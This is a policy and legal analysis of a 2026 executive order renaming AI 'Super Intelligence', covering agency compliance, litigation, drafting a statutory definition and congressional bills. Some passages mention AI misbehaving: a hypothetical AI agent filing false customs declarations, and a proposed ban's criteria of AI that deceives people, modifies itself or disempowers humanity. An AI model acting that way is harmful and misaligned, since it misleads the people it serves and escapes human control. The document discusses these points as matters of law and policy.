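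Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the White House group. The department issued guidance on corporate compliance in coordination with its task force, whose co-chair is Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general (U.S. Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*, 2026). The distinction between the two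 groups matters because the Attorney General, unlike the Director of National Intelligence, can tell federal prosecutors how to assess a company.

Accounts of the guidance disagree on what "SI" means. The department's press release uses the term throughout without defining it. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) calls it the department's term for "advanced AI", while Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) explains it as "artificial intelligence" when quoting the nine-page memo. Smalley's reading fits the order better, because a new policy document should use the term as the President defined it.

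Suppose an insurer has a powerful chatbot and a much simpler program that learned to flag suspicious claims. Both are SI under the order's definition, but an insurer that takes SI to mean advanced AI might write controls only for the chatbot. The insurer would be wise to cover both whatever the definition, since fraud committed with the simpler program is still fraud. The department's general guide to corporate compliance, as revised in 2024, also covers AI and uses a definition based on section 238(g) that includes both systems.

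The guidance memo, as Smalley quotes it, "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular technology or testing method. But it can still affect whether prosecutors charge a company, because they consider the company's compliance programme when they decide.

If a freight company's AI agent started understating the value of goods on customs declarations, the existing laws on false declarations would apply. Under the memo, unplanned behaviour by the system does not by itself make the company criminally liable, and prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. They may give the company credit if its managers had limited what the agent could file and then noticed, corrected and reported the errors, even though the company's controls failed to prevent them. Telling the agent to "follow the law" would not be enough to show that the controls worked.

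The memo also cites September's voluntary industry accord, so prosecutors may now refer to the accord when they assess a company's controls, even if the company never signed it. Courts generally do not enforce the department's internal guidance, so a company that received less credit than it expected would have little chance of winning a suit over the memo.

### Required, optional and allowed

Much of what looks like inconsistency comes from agencies doing more than the order asks, or from old text that it lets them keep.

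| Case | Wording | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | "SI" in new communications | Required |
| State Department cable | "SI" in emails, speeches and websites | Required |
| State Department cable | "SI" in official titles | Arguably optional |
| Justice Department guidance | "SI" in a new policy document | Required |
| White House fact sheet | "SI" for earlier policies | Optional |
| NASA | "SI" in digital systems other than websites | Mostly optional |
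| Pentagon | New office name, logo and web address | Mostly optional |
| Energy Department awards | "AI" in project names | Probably allowed |
| Pax Silica page | "AI" further down the page | Allowed in quotations, otherwise due to change |
| National Institutes of Health | "AI" in the 2025 policy | Allowed |

It is unclear whether the order covers official titles. The order lists kinds of document, and a title is not a document, but an official whose title includes "Artificial Intelligence" signs letters with it. The same argument applies to the Pentagon office's name, but not to its logo.

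The optional changes are lawful as long as they don't conflict with a statute or with limits on how an agency may spend its money. Agency heads could have made most of them without the order.

### Enforcement inside the government

The President can dismiss most agency heads, which is probably the strongest reason for them to comply. Wiley Rein lists no penalty or reporting duty among the order's directives. OMB reviews agencies' draft testimony to Congress and can correct it before it leaves the executive branch. An agency's inspector general could report that staff were ignoring the order but could not make them follow it.

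Managers can discipline an employee who refuses a lawful instruction to write "SI". Most permanent civil servants can appeal a dismissal, or a suspension of more than 14 days, to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the Board listed the factors for judging whether a penalty is reasonable, including how serious the offence was and whether it was deliberate. Writing "AI" in an email out of habit would hardly justify more than a reminder. Congress has also protected employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, which would help an official told to write "SI" where a statute requires the old name.

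An employee who simply dislikes the new term has a weak case. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. NASA can therefore require an engineer to write "SI" in a press release, but the engineer can usually say "AI" when writing to a newspaper as a private citizen.

Trump has gone further in his social media posts than in the order. Giella traced Trump's remark about "the enemy" to one of these posts. The remark has no legal force, because it orders no official to act and no law makes it an offence to say "artificial intelligence". But it could hurt the government in court if an agency cancelled a company's contract soon after the company had publicly defended the old term, because the company's lawyers would quote the remark as evidence of retaliation.

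In a post on 27 October, Trump asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would switch, and wrote that "we will be officially BANNING the term" in relevant documents "and everything else". Because the post is about a future step, officials have reason to wait for a formal instruction. They did so in July 2017, when Trump announced on Twitter that transgender people could not serve in the armed forces. The country's most senior military officer told the services that nothing would change until the Secretary of Defense had received the President's direction and issued guidance. A ban on the public's use of the term would also conflict with the First Amendment, even if Trump issued it formally.

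### Lawsuits from outside

A person almost certainly can't sue to force an agency to write "SI". Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, and reading the wrong term on a website is not one. The federal appeals court in Washington also explained in *Meyer v. Bush* (1993) that courts do not review an executive order that deals only with the executive branch's internal management and creates no private rights. The renaming order closely fits that description.

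Opponents of the order would face much the same problem. Since *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court has generally refused to let people challenge federal spending just because they pay taxes, so a taxpayer who objected to paying for the Pentagon's new logo probably couldn't sue on that basis. A state or research group that finds the new name misleading would have to show how the name had harmed it.

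People may be able to sue an agency that uses the order as a reason to deny them something. If an agency refused a records request because it used the old term, the requester could sue under the Freedom of Information Act. A bidder rejected for the same reason could rely on the purchasing statutes. A court could decide these claims without striking down the order, because they would challenge the agency's decision. Suing the agency also avoids a procedural obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" whose actions people can challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act.

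News organisations have the closest precedent. In February 2025 the White House began keeping Associated Press reporters out of the Oval Office and other small events because the agency still wrote "Gulf of Mexico". A trial judge ordered the White House to end the exclusion that April, but in June an appeals court suspended most of that ruling while the case continued. A newspaper that lost access for writing "AI" could bring the same kind of First Amendment claim. It would be challenging the loss of access, since Order 14434 does not govern what newspapers write.

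## The 60-day task of drafting a federal definition

Agencies are carrying out the renaming with a borrowed definition. Trump also ordered work on a permanent definition, which only Congress can enact, and set a deadline of 28 November 2026 for that work.

### What the draft must contain

The order gives the job to Kratsios, as APST. He has to submit:

- proposed legislative language that would give SI a federal definition;
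- possible changes to the statutory definition of AI and to other statutory references to AI;
- recommendations for any further executive action needed to put the definition into use.

Dickey and Wiley Rein's alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, describe the contents similarly. Wiley Rein adds that Kratsios is to consult the heads of other agencies "as appropriate", so he decides which ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that Kratsios must also assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the one in Title 15. Mills writes for a small news site, but Stanciuc also reports that Kratsios must consider whether to replace the existing definition. Kratsios could therefore recommend keeping the Title 15 definition unchanged and adding one sentence that makes SI another name for AI.

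None of these accounts mentions section 238(g). Kratsios could still address it, because it is one of the existing statutory references to AI. If he left it out and Congress enacted his text as a separate definition, federal law would have three general definitions instead of two.

Accounts differ on who receives the draft. The Free Press Journal says Kratsios submits the legislative language to Congress. Wiley Rein names a recipient only for the further recommendations, which go to the President. The President would almost certainly see the draft first, because Kratsios works for him and OMB would normally ask other agencies for objections before the text went to Congress. Even then, the draft is only a suggestion, because only a member of Congress can introduce a bill.

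### Kratsios and the advisory council

Dickey, Wiley Rein and the Free Press Journal all report that the order gives the task to the APST, while Stanciuc and Mills name Kratsios himself. Some accounts mistakenly name the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) instead.

The APST and PCAST are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look alike and Kratsios is both the APST and a member of PCAST. The APST is one adviser on the White House staff, while PCAST is an advisory body that Trump set up in January 2025. Under the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), PCAST has at most 24 members, who must include the APST and the President's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and these two advisers co-chair it. Kratsios can ask the council for its views on a definition, but he does not need its approval.

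Who drafts the definition affects how much of the process the public can see. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, bodies like PCAST have to announce their meetings in the Federal Register and usually hold them in public. These requirements don't apply to an official working alone or to a group made up entirely of federal employees, so Kratsios can consult agency heads in private.

The public had more say in the name. Before signing the order, Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

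### The deadline and what has happened since

Sixty days from the signing was Saturday 28 November 2026. A news search on 6 December found no published draft and no report that Kratsios had submitted one.

He may still have met the deadline. Wiley Rein and Dickey describe a duty to submit the draft, but neither mentions a duty to publish it. The President can keep such advice private for as long as he likes.

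A journalist who requested the draft under the Freedom of Information Act would probably not get it. Trump gave the task to Kratsios as APST, a post on the President's personal staff, and the Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980) that the Act does not cover that staff. The White House could therefore argue that the draft is outside the Act. Kratsios also directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has to answer requests under the Act, but even if that office held a copy, it could rely on the exemption for papers that officials write while a decision is pending.

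If Kratsios did miss the deadline, the consequences are minor. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court let the Labor Department pursue misspent job-training money after it had missed a 120-day deadline, because Congress had not said what should happen if the department was late. Congress had set that deadline by statute, and one that a President sets for his own adviser is even weaker because the President can extend it informally.

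Two earlier tasks give a rough idea of when a draft might appear:

- The Department of War order of September 2025 also set a 60-day period, but the Pentagon did not put its request to Congress until April 2026.
- In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, he asked Kratsios and the special adviser for a legislative recommendation. The White House published a policy framework the following March.

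The first took about seven months from signature to a public request, and the second about three. At those rates, the SI draft would become public between the end of December 2026 and the spring of 2027. But two cases are limited evidence, and a definition is a shorter piece of work than either.

### What a President can change alone

Under the order, SI keeps the scope of the Title 15 definition until a later lawful presidential action or an Act of Congress replaces it. Neither the deadline nor a finished draft changes that, so an agency writing a report on 30 November had to use the same definition as one writing on 30 September.

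Under this interim rule, Trump or the next President could, without asking Congress, sign another order that limits SI to the most capable models when agencies use the term in letters, websites and reports. Either could also adopt the section 238(g) definition, go back to "AI", or pick a third name.

Trump already singled out the most capable models in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to work on the secure deployment of "frontier models". According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the agencies develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA uses to evaluate new models. If the NSA classifies a model as a frontier model, it tells the developer "as appropriate". Companies that have joined the voluntary framework can also ask in advance whether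 a model they are still building is likely to qualify. This did not require legislation because the companies take part by choice.

As the word "lawful" in the interim rule indicates, a new order would affect only documents whose wording the President controls, not statutes or signed contracts. Agencies would then have to update some of those documents. The National Institutes of Health, for example, copied the Title 15 definition into its October notice on SI and would have to issue a new notice.

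An Act that expressly defines SI would replace the order's definition. If Congress only added "content" to the list of outputs in Title 15, the order might keep the 2020 wording, but Trump could settle the question with one sentence in a new order.

### Three ways to write the definition

Kratsios could make SI a synonym for AI, give it a wider or narrower scope, or add a capability threshold. The differences are easiest to see with three systems: a spam filter that learned from examples which messages to block, a public library's chatbot that runs on a fairly small model and recommends books, and a frontier model trained with 3 × 10^26 computing operations. All three are SI under the order as it stands.

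| Draft definition of SI | Spam filter | Library chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for AI under Title 15 | SI | SI | SI |
| Wider: also covers systems that follow typed-in rules | SI | SI | SI |
| Narrower: general-purpose systems only | Not SI | SI | SI |
| Threshold: more than 10^26 training operations | Not SI | Not SI | SI |
| Threshold: surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field | Not SI | Not SI | Disputed |

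#### A pure synonym

The draft could be a single sentence: "The term 'Super Intelligence' means artificial intelligence, as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)." Every system would keep its present status. An agency could keep using the word as it does now, and a company's duties under a federal AI statute would not change.

The drawback is that the name's ordinary meaning would conflict with the definition. The headline summary of *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described Trump as rebranding AI "with an existing term of art". Few people would call a spam filter super intelligent, and courts sometimes consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox. The statute defined "chemical weapon" so broadly that the chemicals seemed to fit.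 The Supreme Court ruled for her, mainly to leave local crimes to the states, but it also relied on what people ordinarily mean by a chemical weapon.

A company that wanted to keep its spam filter out of a federal rule could cite *Bond*, but it would probably lose. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Court applied a statute's definition of "whistleblower" as written, although it excluded an employee whom most people would call one. *Bond* was an unusual case in which the literal reading led to a startling result, and counting a spam filter as AI would not be startling. The company would have a better chance with a system on the edge of the definition, where a judge might use the ordinary meaning of "AI" to decide the case.

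A larger risk arises in statutes that the definition does not reach. Congress often limits a definition to one chapter, as it did in Title 15. If a later Congress used "super intelligence" in another statute without defining it, a court might turn to the technical meaning. The Supreme Court similarly relied on specialist usage in *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), a case about equal pay for men and women. It read "working conditions" as specialists in job evaluation used the phrase, which covered hazards and surroundings but not the time of day.

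#### A wider or narrower scope

A wider definition would make no difference to the three systems, because Title 15 already covers them, but it would matter for other programs. If the draft dropped the requirement that a system builds its model automatically, SI would also include a spam filter that blocks messages containing words on a typed list. Adding "content" to the outputs, as the OECD did, would be a smaller change. It would settle the doubt about image generators without bringing in ordinary software, and it is probably the most useful single change Kratsios could propose.

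A narrower draft could limit SI to systems that perform many kinds of task. That would include the library's chatbot, which can also summarise a novel or translate a letter, but not the spam filter.

This would leave agencies without a term for some programs. If a spam filter stopped being SI while the instruction to avoid "artificial intelligence" stayed in force, an official describing the filter in a report could use neither term. The official could call this filter "machine learning", but that term would not fit every program that the old definition covered and the new one excluded. Trump would have to change the instruction when the definition changed.

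A narrower definition would also do more damage if it replaced the 2020 Act's definition of AI than if it were used alongside it. Congress wrote that Act to support AI research in general. After such a replacement, a university that uses simple machine learning to study crop disease might no longer qualify for the programme, even though Congress had not meant to cut its funding.

Mills argues that if Congress acts on the proposal, differences between federal terms and those in state laws and international standards will become a lasting compliance problem. This objection is stronger if the federal definition changes which systems are covered than if it only gives them a new name. A company can address a second name in one line of its policy, but a second scope requires it to check each product again.

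#### A capability threshold

A threshold fits Trump's stated reasons best, because they concern frontier systems. The difficulty is in choosing a measure.

Computing power is the simplest criterion. California already uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define frontier models. Under that threshold, a library's chatbot would not count as SI if its model took 10^24 operations to train. If the library switched to a frontier model, the chatbot would be running on SI even though it still only recommended books. The draft would therefore have to say whether SI means the model or the product built on it. It would also need a way to update the threshold, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

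A test of ability would be closer to what people care about. The NSA's secret benchmark shows that the government can run one, and developers cannot train a model to pass or fail a test they have not seen. But a secret test suits a voluntary framework better than a statute with penalties, because a company could argue that it had no fair notice of a duty that depended on a test it could not read. Congress could reduce this problem by making the duty start only when the NSA tells the developer about the model's classification.

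The third possible measure is superintelligence in the technical sense, as in the last row of the table. The spam filter and the library's chatbot clearly do not meet it. Mills wrote in October that no current system approaches this threshold, but that depends on which fields one chooses and how one tests them, and the next model could change the answer. An agency would find it hard to apply a definition when experts disagree about whether it covers any system.

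The definition would also complicate a proposal in Congress. On 23 September, six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) treats as one type of AI. If Kratsios adopted this technical meaning, the administration would be promoting by name the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban. If he made the word a synonym for AI, anyone drafting a ban would need to define "superintelligence" carefully, or a hurried reader could think the ban covered all AI, including spam filters.

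Most of the systems that the government uses would fall below any threshold, leaving agencies without a word for them. A narrower scope would create the same problem for far fewer systems.

### What Kratsios's speech suggests

The best public clue to the draft is Kratsios's speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He opposed new international governance structures, promoted American SI technology, and presented SI as a source of economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness. He also described American work to test models, coordinate cybersecurity and give law enforcement tools against harmful uses.

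Wiley Rein thinks these points "seem likely to be the foundation" for any changes to the definition. The firm also expects them to shape related changes to the 2020 Act, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (which supports chip manufacturing and scientific research), and the laws that authorise AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. This view is understandable because the person who gave the speech is also writing the draft.

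The aims Kratsios set out in the speech do not all favour the same definition. A broad one would suit growth and scientific discovery, because researchers and companies make heavy use of simple systems. Model testing and cybersecurity mostly concern the strongest models, so a threshold would suit them. His opposition to rules that hold back innovation could support either, because a broad definition does not harm developers if it carries no duties, and a threshold would spare smaller companies if Congress added duties.

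The definition seems most likely to be a synonym for "artificial intelligence", perhaps with "content" added. That would need the least new text and keep agencies' current usage correct. A definition with a threshold would require Trump to let officials write "artificial intelligence" again for everything below it, and in October he was promising to ban the term.

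## What Congress would have to enact

Wiley Rein treats the order as a sign that the administration will ask Congress to change the law. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the firm points out that, besides choosing a new word for government websites, Trump told Kratsios to draft a statutory definition and started a process to evaluate "conforming amendments to existing federal statutes".

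The reasoning is sound, because a President who wanted only to change official wording would not need draft legislation. But it concerns what the administration may request, which is poor evidence of what Congress will pass. Wiley Rein published the alert on 2 October, a month before the elections that gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Dickey, writing two days earlier, gave more weight to the immediate change, calling it "linguistic, not a wholesale rewrite of U.S. laws governing AI".

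### Conforming amendments

A conforming amendment changes an existing statute so that its wording matches a newly enacted term or definition. Without such amendments, an Act defining Super Intelligence would have little effect, because the research programmes and reporting duties that Congress has created would still concern "artificial intelligence".

To rename the term in the Title 15 definition, Congress would amend section 5002(3) of the 2020 Act by striking "artificial intelligence" and inserting "Super Intelligence". The bill would cite the Act because Congress never enacted title 15 of the Code as a law in its own right. The Code only reproduces the Act's text, as section 9401(3). This edit is easy to write, but finding all the other provisions that depend on the definition is harder.

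Much of the legislation that Wiley Rein expects the administration to revisit is in chapter 119 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024). The chapter has sections on AI research and education at the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department's AI research programme, and an Artificial Intelligence Center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its "Veterans' health initiative" section also concerns the Energy Department's use of AI, but a drafter who searched only the headings would miss it. Changing the definition of AI would not rename the NOAA centre or the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, so Congress would have to amend each name separately.

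NIST's main instructions on AI, which include developing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, are in title 15 but outside chapter 119, so an amendment limited to that chapter would not change them. NIST would then write standards for "artificial intelligence" while the NSF funded research on "Super Intelligence", although Congress assigned both tasks in the same Act.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which Wiley Rein also lists, raises a different problem because it takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from section 5002 of the 2020 Act. If Congress renamed the term there without amending the CHIPS Act, the CHIPS Act would rely on section 5002 for a term that section no longer defined. A court would probably apply the 2020 wording, under the rule for specific references that the Supreme Court restated in *Jam*. That would do no harm if SI were only a new name for AI. But if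 Congress had also narrowed the definition, a university's crop disease project could count as AI under the CHIPS Act and fall outside the amended 2020 Act.

### One general clause or many edits

Congress could avoid most of this searching with a general clause. When it renamed the General Accounting Office as the Government Accountability Office in 2004, it provided that any reference to the old name in a law, regulation or other official paper counted as a reference to the new one. A similar clause for AI might read: "Any reference in federal law to artificial intelligence is a reference to Super Intelligence."

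The clause would take effect everywhere at once. But existing statutes could keep the old wording, so a reader of the CHIPS Act would still see "artificial intelligence" and would need to know about the clause.

The 2004 clause worked well because there was only one General Accounting Office, but artificial intelligence has more than one statutory definition. If Congress gave SI the Title 15 definition and added the general clause, a court might conclude that Congress had also put that definition into the Advancing American AI Act, which relies on section 238(g). Agencies could then drop some systems from their AI inventories, such as software that follows a hand-written model of human reasoning. A good counterargument is that Congress's specific reference to section 238(g) should prevail over a general clause, but Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that every reference keeps the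 definition it had before.

Congress did something similar in Rosa's Law, a 2010 Act that replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in a list of education, health and labour statutes. It amended each provision separately and added a rule that the new words did not change anyone's eligibility, rights or responsibilities, or oblige states to change their own laws. It also included a general clause that treated the old term as the new one in regulations that agencies had not yet updated.

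Drafters making separate edits can leave things out. Rosa's Law did not list Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, so the old term stayed in the Medicaid statute. Separate edits also take a lot of drafting; the Pentagon requested almost 7,600 changes.

For SI, Congress would probably do best to edit the definitions and the names of offices individually, cover everything else with a general clause, and copy the rule from Rosa's Law that the new wording changes nobody's rights or duties. Even then, a later Congress could go back to writing "artificial intelligence" in new statutes, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

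### The older meaning of superintelligence

The statutory edits would not be mostly clerical, because the phrase "super intelligence" has a history. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later popularised the word "superintelligence" in a 1998 paper and a 2014 book with that title. The paper used it for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

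Roll Call describes superintelligence as more advanced than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system that could equal human reasoning. AI companies' definitions differ slightly, according to Giella, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used "superintelligence" in this sense when he warned about losing control of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

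The word for this idea sounds the same as Trump's term when spoken. If a senator at a hearing asked how many superintelligence systems a department runs, an official following the order could truthfully give a number that includes its spam filters.

### What a ban would cover

The clash matters most for the bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines "artificial superintelligence" in two alternative ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

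The word "match" in the sponsors' summary makes the ban wider than news reports suggest. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call has similar wording. With "match", a system that only equals people would be illegal too, so the ban would include AGI. The summary leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. If it is with an average person, prosecutors could argue that some of the strongest models of December 2026 already qualify.

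Sanders and Casar would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. Individuals who broke the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

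Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it would also ban those with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Taken alone, the self-modification criterion could cover a spam filter that retrains itself every night. Casar clearly does not intend that, so the final text would need to narrow the criterion.

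Suppose Congress had already made SI the statutory name for everything that Title 15 calls AI. The Sanders–Casar ban would not expand to cover all AI, because the bill defines the banned systems itself, but its wording would become strange. The definition begins with "an artificial intelligence system", so under a general clause it would describe a Super Intelligence system whose abilities match a human's. The job of preventing superintelligence would also belong to a Department of Super Intelligence if Congress updated the new department's name.

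A shorter ban that did not define its term would be more dangerous. This mistake is easy to make. Sanders and Casar drop the word "artificial" in one part of their summary, where they aim to "ban superintelligence around the world". The table applies both kinds of ban to the spam filter, library chatbot and frontier model from the previous section, assuming that SI is the statutory name for all AI.

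| System | Sanders–Casar definition | Ban on "super intelligence" with no definition of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Probably not banned | Banned on a literal reading |
| Library chatbot | Probably not banned | Banned on a literal reading |
| Frontier model | Arguably banned | Banned on a literal reading |

A court would very probably reject the literal reading. Congress could apply its definition of SI to all federal statutes by adding it to the Dictionary Act, a set of default definitions at the start of the U.S. Code. Those definitions apply "unless the context indicates otherwise". The Supreme Court relied on this exception in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), which concerned a law that lets poor people sue without paying court fees in advance. "Person" normally includes associations, but the Court held that in this law it meant only individuals. If the literal reading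 imposed a long prison sentence for building a spam filter, that would be at least as strong a sign that Congress meant something narrower.

Courts also resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute's meaning in the defendant's favour, but a start-up would not want to depend on this when deciding whether to release a product.

### Whether the old name is out of date

Trump argues that the old name no longer fits the technology. Giella reports that on 4 December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super," and called SI "a much more accurate term", though he added that it might sometimes be "too super". Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, partly agrees. He told Giella that the industry is moving from specialised algorithms to more versatile systems, and that the new term reflects this.

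The word "artificial" describes where the intelligence comes from, and people still build these systems, although the 1955 phrase "artificial intelligence" tells people little about what a model can do in 2026. A statute can also work under an old name. Prosecutors use the federal wire fraud law, which dates from 1952, against people who commit fraud by email, and nobody has needed to rename it. If the Title 15 definition has fallen behind, as it may have for image generators, Congress can amend it and keep the name.

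Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed in a post on X on 1 December that from next year Congress "will not call artificial intelligence by the term SI". He made one exception, for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it.

Lieu's exception keeps the older meaning of "super intelligence", which is sensible as English but could cause the confusion he wants to avoid if it appeared in a statute. Suppose that in 2027 Congress required agencies to report any accident involving "super intelligence", meaning a few extremely capable models. Agency staff, who have used the term for all AI since September 2026, might report accidents involving chatbots and spam filters. Congress could prevent this by using the term "frontier model" and defining it, as California did.

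Lieu also cannot stop other members from introducing bills that say "SI". But House Democrats have just chosen him to chair their caucus, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported, so his post is a better guide to the next House than one member's opinion usually is.

### Prospects in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then lapse. No draft of a bill to adopt SI has been published, and one would need a sponsor and the approval of both houses within four weeks. Republicans still control both houses, but most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so they could not pass the bill without Democratic votes.

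Members had already introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The better-known proposals use the old name:

- Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Under the bill, developers of the most powerful "AI systems" would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).
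- A bipartisan group in the House proposed a national AI framework in June that would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into statute, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
- Sanders and Casar use "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general and "artificial superintelligence" for the systems they want to ban.

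This is weak evidence of resistance to the new name, because all three proposals predate the order. But a member who wanted to switch to SI would have to rewrite bills that colleagues in both parties have already discussed under the old name. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before January and has shown no sign of renaming it.

The annual defence authorisation act would be the natural place for a new definition, since both general definitions of AI became law in such acts. The House approved a defence bill containing the Department of War name in July, two months before Trump signed the order, so the bill's provisions on AI almost certainly use the old term. Negotiators from the two houses could still add "SI" to the final act for fiscal year 2027. The Department of War provision is a discouraging precedent, because it came in a bill that passed the House by only four votes,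 and that name had at least been the department's title before.

Democrats will control both houses from January, and AI regulation will get more attention. In September, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but did not expect quick results (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). Since the elections, a congresswoman has renewed the call for a ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator and is about to join the House, wants "very strong action" (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). His experience is relevant because SB 53 singles out the most powerful models without renaming AI.

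The Sanders–Casar bill faced "long odds" in the Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti. Its chances will be better in committee next year, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto would take many Republican votes.

Trump can use his veto to block most AI bills, but he cannot use it to make Congress write "Super Intelligence" in them, because he has to accept or reject the whole text of a bill. He could call the technology SI in a signing statement, the comment that presidents often publish with a new law, but this would not change the statute. He seems very unlikely to veto a bill he otherwise liked because it used the term "artificial intelligence".

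SI is most likely to enter federal statutes through a trade. Democrats who wanted Trump to sign safety rules for frontier models could offer in return a sentence making SI another name for AI. If the bill included a rule like the one in Rosa's Law, they would give up little of substance, though Lieu would have to explain his guarantee. There is no sign of such a bargain so far, and Congress will probably keep writing "artificial intelligence".

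Congress could also try to end the renaming inside the executive branch. It would usually do this with a rider, a short condition in a spending bill, barring agencies from using their budgets to carry out Order 14434. Trump could veto the bill, but he would risk a government shutdown over the renaming. Democrats might also decide that the subject is not worth the fight. A badly drafted rider could leave an agency such as NASA unsure whether it may pay someone to change "SI" back to "AI".
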